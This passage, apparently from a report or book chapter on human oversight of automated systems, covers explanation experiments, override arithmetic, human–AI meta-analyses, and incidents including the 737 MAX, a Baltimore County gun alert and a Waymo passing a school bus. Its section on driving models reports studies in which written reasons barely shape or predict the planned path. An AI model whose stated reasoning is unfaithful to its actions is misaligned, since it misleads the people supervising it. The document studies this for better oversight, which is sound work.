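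Recent experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. At those rates, explanations would add about three correct decisions per 100, largely because most of the advice was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on AI predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not improve.

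Some medical results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were scored on the average of two figures, the share of melanomas they found and the share of harmless lesions they cleared. Their mean score was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The mean could have risen because doctors accepted more correct advice, even if they caught no more of the AI's errors.

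*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a rise from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps, and faster reading. Only three radiologists took part. Each saw the scans first without heat maps and then with them, so familiarity with the scans could explain some or all of the gain.

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named heat maps and confidence levels as the most essential features of an AI aid. One said the heat map "helps boost my confidence", but a heat map does harm if it boosts confidence in wrong findings as much as in right ones.

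### Explanations under time pressure

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The second choice took 1.9 times as long with the important features highlighted as with no explanation, and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. People spent only about half as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with them, so if they and the AI had made the same mistake, they were less likely to study the explanation that might have revealed it.

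People also rely more on the machine when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved their estimates on pathology images towards an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

Extra time may not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter criterion than greater sensitivity, though harder cases may also have taken longer.

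Pictures might suit a hurried operator better than text. *SketchXplain* (2026) tested how well people grasped visual explanations of facial expressions at a glance, but not whether the explanations helped them catch the AI's errors.

### The stated reasons of driving models

Some experimental driving systems write a reason before they plan a path, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is entering a crossing. These vision-language-action models combine camera images with text. Their reasons could help a supervisor judge the car, but only if the car does what the text describes.

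In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different information and used simulation to score their plans for the next three seconds. The driving data in the table are the car's speed, recent path and route, supplied as text.

| What the model used | Planning score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, driving data and written reasoning | 92.4 |
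| Images and driving data | 92.6 |
| Driving data only | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning | 79.2 |

The model planned just as well without reasoning or images. In ordinary traffic, a car can often continue its recent motion safely for three seconds, so the test may have required little else. But the researchers also replaced the decision in the written reasoning with one that contradicted the scene, and the score hardly changed (92.2). When they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, the plan reversed direction, but the text still gave the correct reason for the original manoeuvre.

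In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons four existing driving models gave, for example changing a reason for moving left around a truck into one for moving right. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved the car's path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or replacing it with dots affected the path more than changing its meaning did.

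Responding only weakly to a false reason can be good driving, since the cameras still show the truck. But the weak response does mean that the text isn't what mainly determines the car's path. A supervisor may not need the text to determine the path, as long as it reliably predicts what the car will do. Manalu and colleagues checked this by comparing the stated direction with the side on which the planned path ended.

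| Model and test set | Plans that matched the stated direction |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, even though editing the text has little effect on the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same inputs. For the Alpamayo models, the text predicted direction no better than chance. That result may overstate the problem, because a car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left.

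NVIDIA reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that further training improved the consistency between the model's reasons and its actions by 37%. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received this kind of training, but Alpamayo-1.5 had. That may explain why Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes in meaning, though its stated direction was no more reliable.

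Better driving doesn't guarantee better reasons either. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had a person compare 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs from before and after such training. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then rewarded a model for giving reasons that matched the scene, were consistent with each other and fitted the path, which improved consistency by 4% over the best existing method. They note that a model could pass all these checks while computing its path some other way.

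*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about what was causing a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for the changed scenes, although a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate link.

People treat a car's explanations as evidence about its driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulation with 232 participants in which wrong explanations reduced people's confidence in the car's driving and their willingness to rely on it. Judging the driving by the explanations is sensible if wrong explanations tend to accompany bad driving. But if a model's explanations are only loosely connected to the path it chooses, a driver who judges it this way could take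 over from a car that is driving well or trust one that is driving badly.

### Understanding or independent evidence

Researchers disagree about how much an operator needs to understand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that get them to weigh the evidence themselves.

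Gaube and colleagues hold that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed. On this view, it is irresponsible to override a machine without knowing why it acted, because the machine may have detected something the person missed. Operators often want this knowledge. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants asked for insight into the AI's decisions and preferred to use its known weaknesses to find errors rather than check every answer.

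The opposing view is that people need only independent evidence and some knowledge of when the system fails. A passenger who sees a bus heading for a wall can pull the emergency brake without knowing how the steering works. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation.

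Both sides can agree that a police officer should know that face recognition works poorly in glare, but they differ over whether the officer also needs to know what caused a particular match.

A driver watching the road usually does not need to know why the car made a mistake. If the car fails to slow for a red light, the driver can see the light and brake. Stopping to read an explanation could be dangerous, because at four words a second, an 11-word explanation takes nearly three of the 4.9 seconds available in the earlier lorry example. The driver does need to know when the car fails, and the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment did not.

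Understanding matters more when the car does something the driver can't explain. Suppose it brakes on an apparently empty road. It may have detected a child behind a parked van, or it may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A driver who presses the accelerator without knowing which is taking a serious risk. A truthful reason would help, but the driving experiments show that the written reason may not be truthful. A display that marks the detected object on the camera image would be more useful, because the driver could look at that spot.

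An operator who sees only what the machine shows cannot check it in this way. The Patriot crew in 2003 saw a returning aircraft labelled as a missile. An on-screen note that the object's speed and path matched a missile's would only have restated the classification. The crew needed evidence from outside the system, such as radio contact with the aircraft, or knowledge that the system made this kind of mistake.

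Separate parts of one machine's output can look like independent evidence when they are not. In the used-car experiment, some participants also saw separate AI assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time either way. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. The participants' habit was understandable, since agreement is often a good sign in real systems, but here agreement made the advice more persuasive without revealing its errors.

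An operator who cannot see the scene therefore depends on knowledge of the machine, as the first side argues. But it would help the operator most to know whether this particular output is likely to be wrong, which is the knowledge the second side asks for.

### Confidence and warnings of unfamiliar input

When a system's confidence scores are calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are right. Neural networks often produce poorly calibrated scores, but developers can correct them using cases with known answers. Bansal and colleagues did this before their experiment. For each type of review, the AI gave 50 answers, and seven of its eight errors were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. An operator could have caught most of the errors by concentrating on those 25.

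The eighth error had a high confidence score, which is the hardest kind of error to catch. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that gave reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for both possible answers when its confidence was low. People followed the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the score alone. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the display gave them no reason to doubt a wrong answer that had a high score.

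Calibration can also fail when the system moves. Suppose an 80% score is correct at a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease. At another clinic where only 1% have it, the same picture should get a score of about 27%, even if the disease looks identical in both places:

odds of disease = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 equal a probability of 27%. An operator at the second clinic who trusted the 80% figure would be wrong nearly three times in four.

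Keeping only the more confident half of one X-ray network's findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, which is useful but leaves many errors. The alert threshold transferred even less well between sites. At the NIH, the same network detected 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it detected one of 121. It still tended to give higher scores to patients with the condition than to those without it, but operators who saw only its alerts would have had no sign of the other 120. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds with a sample of local cases before using such a system.

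Software can also warn that an input is unlike the pictures it was trained on, such as when a self-driving car enters thick fog or a hospital installs a new X-ray scanner. But an unfamiliar input does not always produce an error. The networks' heat maps shifted at new hospitals, though in no consistent direction, so the shift was no guide to whether the networks' findings had become less reliable. In Hanoi, both networks separated patients with and without each condition better than they had at the NIH, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more accurate. A warning there might have led doctors to distrust the networks even though their rankings of patients were most accurate there.

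A system can also make errors on familiar inputs. The police system mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother because the two men look alike, and a warning about unusual pictures would not have caught the mistake.

Either kind of warning is most useful to someone who can check another way. A driver can look at the road, and a radiologist can study the scan or ask a colleague. An operator who has no other way to check can only fall back on a safe default, such as stopping the car or holding fire. In air defence, even holding fire can lead to deaths if the missile is real.

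## What happens when a person overrides the machine

An operator who distrusts an output can override it by cancelling it, reversing it or replacing it with their own decision. Most of a good machine's outputs are right, so its operator has far more chances to spoil a right output than to correct a wrong one.

### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and gets a proportion p of them wrong. The operator reverses a share h of the wrong outputs and a share c of the right ones. The error rate with oversight is

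p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

The first term is the errors the operator misses, and the second is the new errors the operator creates. The machine alone has an error rate of p, so oversight reduces errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × c

If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the operator catches 60% of its errors, overrides reduce the total number of errors only if c, the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly changes, stays below 0.01 × 0.6 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.6%. The table applies this to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong before the operator sees them.

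| Share of right outputs reversed (c) | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.6% | 60 | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 5% | 60 | 495 | 535 |

An operator who catches most of the machine's mistakes can still more than double the number of errors by wrongly reversing one correct output in 50. As the machine becomes more accurate, the operator can wrongly reverse fewer correct outputs before adding more errors than they remove. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the same operator breaks even at one wrong reversal per 15 correct outputs. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the operator breaks even at about one in 1,700.

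An operator can stay within the limit by intervening less often. When p is 1%, the earlier formula for β* implies that an operator who wants the fewest errors should override only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. A clear view of a red light meets that standard, but a vague feeling that something is off doesn't. Even an operator who is worse than the machine overall can reduce errors by overriding it only in clear cases.

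The limit also changes when one mistake does more harm than the other. Let B be the harm avoided by correcting a wrong output and K the harm caused by reversing a right one. Oversight then reduces total harm only if

c < [p ÷ (1 − p)] × h × (B ÷ K)

Suppose a weapon system proposes targets, and attacking the wrong one does 100 times as much harm as wrongly holding fire. With p at 1% and h at 60%, the operator can reject up to 61% of the correct proposals and still reduce harm. Suppose instead that a driver can cancel a car's emergency braking, and cancelling it when the danger is real does 20 times as much harm as allowing unnecessary braking. With the same p and h, the driver reduces harm only by cancelling fewer than about one in 3,300 necessary brakings. This is a reason to make overrides easier or harder depending on which mistake is worse. The formula leaves out the operator's time and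 any harm caused by waiting for a decision.

### People and AI in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, to examine whether people working with AI do better than either could alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

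The results are in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. A positive figure means the person and AI together did better than the comparison.

| Compared with | Tasks | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | All | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
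| Whichever was better alone | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Whichever was better alone | Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone | Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 |

The last figure could be due to chance. Overall, AI helped people, but in the average experiment the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. Two tasks from one of the studies show how this happens. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Per 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Per 100 bird pictures, they corrected 17 more of its answers than they spoiled.

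Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust it. Employers tend to install a machine where it outperforms the people who will supervise it, so those supervisors may be worse at judging when to trust it. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The comparison is demanding because an employer doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better, and because picking the higher score in each experiment slightly favours the winner, since luck raises some scores. Results also varied widely between experiments. Average accuracy gives trivial and fatal errors equal weight, so a supervisor who lowers it might still prevent a disaster. A supervisor also has far more errors to catch with an AI that is wrong 27% of the time than with most live systems.

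Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, objected that most of the participants had no chance to learn when to rely on the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, combinations of people and AI averaged 0.12 above the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback, and 0.17 below it when they did not. Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

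The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Perhaps people can use an explanation only after learning which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers. But the figure with feedback is uncertain, as it rests on just 24 results, and no experiment had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues' argument that in many such experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information given.

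Many people who supervise automated systems in real time, like the passport officers mentioned earlier, get little feedback of this kind. For example, a driver who brakes never finds out whether the car would have braked by itself.

A newer analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images, found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work improves results, but it suggests giving the supervisor something to do that the machine cannot, such as phoning the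 scene, instead of having them repeat its judgement.

### Cars without a brake pedal

Even a well-judged override cannot take effect without a control. In July 2026, US regulators allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to carry paying passengers in vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The exemption waives parts of eight safety standards until 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026) and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

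NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has also proposed to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, and vehicles that keep manual controls would have to meet all the existing rules. NHTSA set out the change in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* (2026). It published the proposal on 26 June and later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

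A stopping-distance test shows that the brakes work once the software applies them, but not that the software will brake for a pedestrian. NHTSA is developing separate standards for how automated vehicles behave in traffic. Until those exist, it relies on its power to investigate defects and order recalls. It can also withdraw Zoox's exemption, and it requires the company to report crashes and inappropriate stops and to keep all its remote operators in the United States.

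Removing the brake pedal may reduce safety only slightly on an ordinary ride. Zoox passengers sit in two rows facing each other, so half of them have their backs to the road ahead. A passenger who looked up from a conversation and stamped on a brake pedal would probably often be wrong to brake, and could cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA found that the vehicle is as safe as an equivalent one that meets the waived standards, according to Carrier Management.

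The loss of manual controls matters more when the vehicle has stopped in the wrong place, because a firefighter cannot get in and drive it away. In the same month as the approval, NHTSA warned the industry about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke. Unlike a pedal, remote help requires a working connection and an operator who is free to answer.

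### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had working controls, but a program called MCAS could undo what they did with them. It tilted the adjustable surface at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manuals.

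On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control program, pushed the nose down. The captain used the switches on his control column to bring the nose back up. This interrupted MCAS, but it started again five seconds later. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

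Each of the captain's corrections worked for a few seconds, so the override would have passed a test that checked only whether it had an effect. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that feature for MCAS, because the program was meant to operate while a pilot was pulling back.

Two other switches cut the power to the motor that moved the tail surface. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used them, on 10 March 2019. With the power off, they had to move the surface by turning a wheel by hand, and at their speed the force of the air made the wheel too stiff. Flight data indicate that the power was later back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board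 died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator. Before the aircraft returned to service, US regulators required MCAS to compare both sensors, which makes a false activation less likely. To ensure that pilots prevail if one still happens, they also required that MCAS activate only once for each high reading and that pilots always be able to overcome it by pulling back on the column.

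### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers cancelled a false alert within two minutes, but armed police still confronted a student. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches live camera footage for guns. Trained safety staff at the district's central office validate or cancel each alert, and police are supposed to respond only if the staff validate it. Other employees receive the alerts and cancellations for information only.

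Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of events at Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Reviewers examine it and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

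The student, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of crisps, and police drew their guns on him. The cancellation was fast enough, coming 11 minutes before the principal's call. According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture to look at the student's hand. The inspector general concluded that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

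The system had sent the alert to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. Any of them might act on it, so all of them had to know it had been cancelled. The principal could also contact the police without going through the reviewers. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to a person's report of a weapon, which probably sounded more reliable than an unconfirmed software alert.

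The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. A stronger remedy would be to replace the picture on every recipient's screen when an alert is canceled, so that nobody could keep studying it. Police dispatchers could also check an alert's status with the reviewers before sending anyone, though this would delay the response if the gun were real.

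### Line calls at Wimbledon

A person who can overrule a machine may not realize when they need to. In 2025, the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced their line judges with cameras and software that call balls out. Under the rules, if the system failed to make a call, the umpire was to make it and have the point replayed only if he could not tell where the ball had landed.

On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball clearly out. The system made no call. The umpire stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost that game but won the match. She said afterwards that the umpire had told her he also saw the ball land out, in which case he could have awarded her the point.

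The organisers explained that an operator had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court for one game. The system missed three calls there. The umpire made two of them himself, although nobody had told him the tracking was off. On the third, he apparently hesitated to trust his own eyes over a system that was supposed to be working. An indicator on his screen could have shown him that he had to make the calls.

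Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking, because one of them had used it wrongly and they rarely needed it during play. In terms of the earlier formula, c had caused harm and h could bring little benefit. The change could not prevent other failures. Two days later the system called "fault" in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, and the umpire had that point replayed too.

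### The Austin school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in which the right person used the control and it overrode the automated system, but the person gave the wrong answer.

At about 7.55 am, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on its side that tell other drivers to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier between opposing traffic, and Texas law required traffic both ways to wait. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

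An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and none hit anyone.

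The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to commit a violation. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer, or published what the agent could see, how long they looked or how many other requests were waiting. A poor picture, a hurried glance and a misunderstanding of the question would each need a different remedy. Remote latency alone seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus's signals were on throughout.

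The car did not reject the answer, although Waymo later told Senator Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It may have been unable to. The car would not have needed to send the question if its software had detected with certainty that the signals were on, and a human answer cannot resolve that uncertainty if the car ignores any answer that conflicts with its own assessment.

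Sending a car past a loading bus does far more harm than making it wait unnecessarily. Suppose it does 1,000 times as much harm, half of the stops that lead to such a question are unnecessary, and agents correctly release the car from 95% of those. The agents then do more good than harm only if they wrongly release fewer than about one in 1,000 of the cars that should keep waiting. A hurried person answering yes-or-no questions about video could easily make that mistake more often.

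Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. But both would see the same pictures, so a blurred or badly framed view could mislead them both. It might be safer for the car to wait until the bus moves off or its signals visibly go out, and to ask for help only if neither happens within a few minutes.

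The incident was one of many. Waymo had updated its software on 17 November 2025 to correct a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had made changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off. Waymo refused, and the district, though best placed to see the problem, had no power to suspend the service.

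The district eventually documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives these cameras as the main reason the reports came from Austin. Similar incidents elsewhere may therefore have gone unrecorded.

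The NTSB had not published final findings by September 2026, and Koopman expected its full report to take one to two years. The board has added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370 (2026). In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

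NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. If many did, better detection software would help only by reducing the number of questions sent to agents, and Waymo would also need to change how agents answer them.

### What override rates can show

Organisations often count how many outputs their operators override, because the system logs it automatically. A low rate can look like rubber-stamping and a high one like careful supervision. But the rate adds good and bad overrides together:

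override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × c

The table compares two operators who supervise a machine that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Wrong outputs reversed (h) | Right outputs reversed (c) | Override rate | Error rate with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

Both override 1.1% of the outputs. One slightly reduces the number of errors, and the other nearly doubles it.

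The Baltimore County system shows the same difficulty. Its software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Baltimore Banner reports that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Staff must have dismissed nearly all of the others. This shows that the software raised many unnecessary alerts, but not that the reviewers were good at recognising a gun, because a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have had almost the same record until a real gun appeared.

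An override rate is more informative when the machine's error rate has been measured separately. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and operators override 0.1% of its outputs, they can't be catching more than a tenth of its errors. If they override 3%, at most 1% can be corrections, so at least 2% must be correct outputs that they replaced with wrong ones. Operators who override more than twice as many outputs as the machine gets wrong must be increasing the total number of errors. They may still be reducing harm if the errors they prevent are much worse than the ones they create.

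If overrides double in the week after a software update, the update may have made the machine worse or changed the display in a way that causes operators to misread it. If one operator overrides far less often than colleagues who receive a similar mix of cases, a manager has reason to review that operator's decisions. Setting a target for the override rate would make these comparisons unreliable, since operators could meet it by accepting or rejecting doubtful cases without examining them.

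Judging whether an override was right requires establishing what the correct output was. This is fairly easy for a recorded picture, but harder when the override changes events. When a driver brakes, for example, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers can rerun the software on the recorded sensor data, but once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, they have to guess how other road users would have reacted.

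The outputs that operators accept also need checking, because they contain the missed errors. The better operator in the table lets through about four errors in every 1,000 accepted outputs. An auditor who checked 1,000 accepted outputs could find anywhere from one to eight errors by chance, which is too wide a range to tell a good month from a bad one. Planted errors measure h more precisely for the same effort, provided that operators cannot tell them from real ones. Measuring c requires correct outputs that look suspicious, which few tests include.

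If robotaxi companies published how often their remote staff help the vehicles, the figure would show how much the vehicles depend on people and whether there are enough staff, but not how good the advice is. The exchange in Austin, for example, would appear as a success in a count of requests answered.

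## Human control set before the moment of action

An operator can override a machine only if there is time. If a machine has to act within a second, people can still control it by setting limits in advance and reviewing the results afterwards. In United Nations talks on weapons, Turkey said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

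### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who helped design or operate it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

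Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to strong reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to rescue a neighbour sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act, so it must also respond to reasons.

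Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal. A system that tracks something has a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate across the full range of conditions it may operate in. People still have to decide which rates are good enough.

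The reasons a system responds to need not be those of the person using it. A driverless car that stops at a red light while its passenger is late for work is responding to the reasons of the people who wrote the traffic laws. A system can also follow an immediate instruction perfectly but fail to serve its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as good "proximal" and failed "distal" tracking. For example, a car told to pull over might do so in front of a fire station.

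Neither condition requires a person to control the system at the moment it acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander who activates a weapon can be responsible for what it does hours later. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon.

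Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. The commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians might be present, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Few commanders may understand the technology well enough to do this.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets them, because the weapon does what the commander wants and it is clear who is to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites the opposing view that a system must respond to reasons that actually justify an action, whatever its user wants. On either view, someone still has to judge whether the limits themselves are acceptable.

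### What people decide, and when

| Tool | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Where, at what speed and in what weather the machine may act alone | Before release and before each expansion |
| Limits on a weapon | Types of target, area, duration and number of strikes | Before each activation |
| Watchlist and threshold | Whom to look for and how strong a match must be | Before each deployment |
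| Minimal risk condition | What the machine does when it cannot continue | During design |
| Safety monitor | Which actions a separate program blocks | During design and testing |
| Audit | What to record, what to check and which findings force a change | Before release for the records, afterwards for the checks |

A company might allow its self-driving cars to operate only on mapped streets, below a certain speed and when there is no fog. The map boundary is easy to enforce, but the fog limit works only if the car can detect fog. People can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that cars unable to deal safely with cyclists could be given a separate lane away from them.

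Autonomous weapons need especially tight limits because their users do not know exactly what they will hit, or when. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be lawful. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

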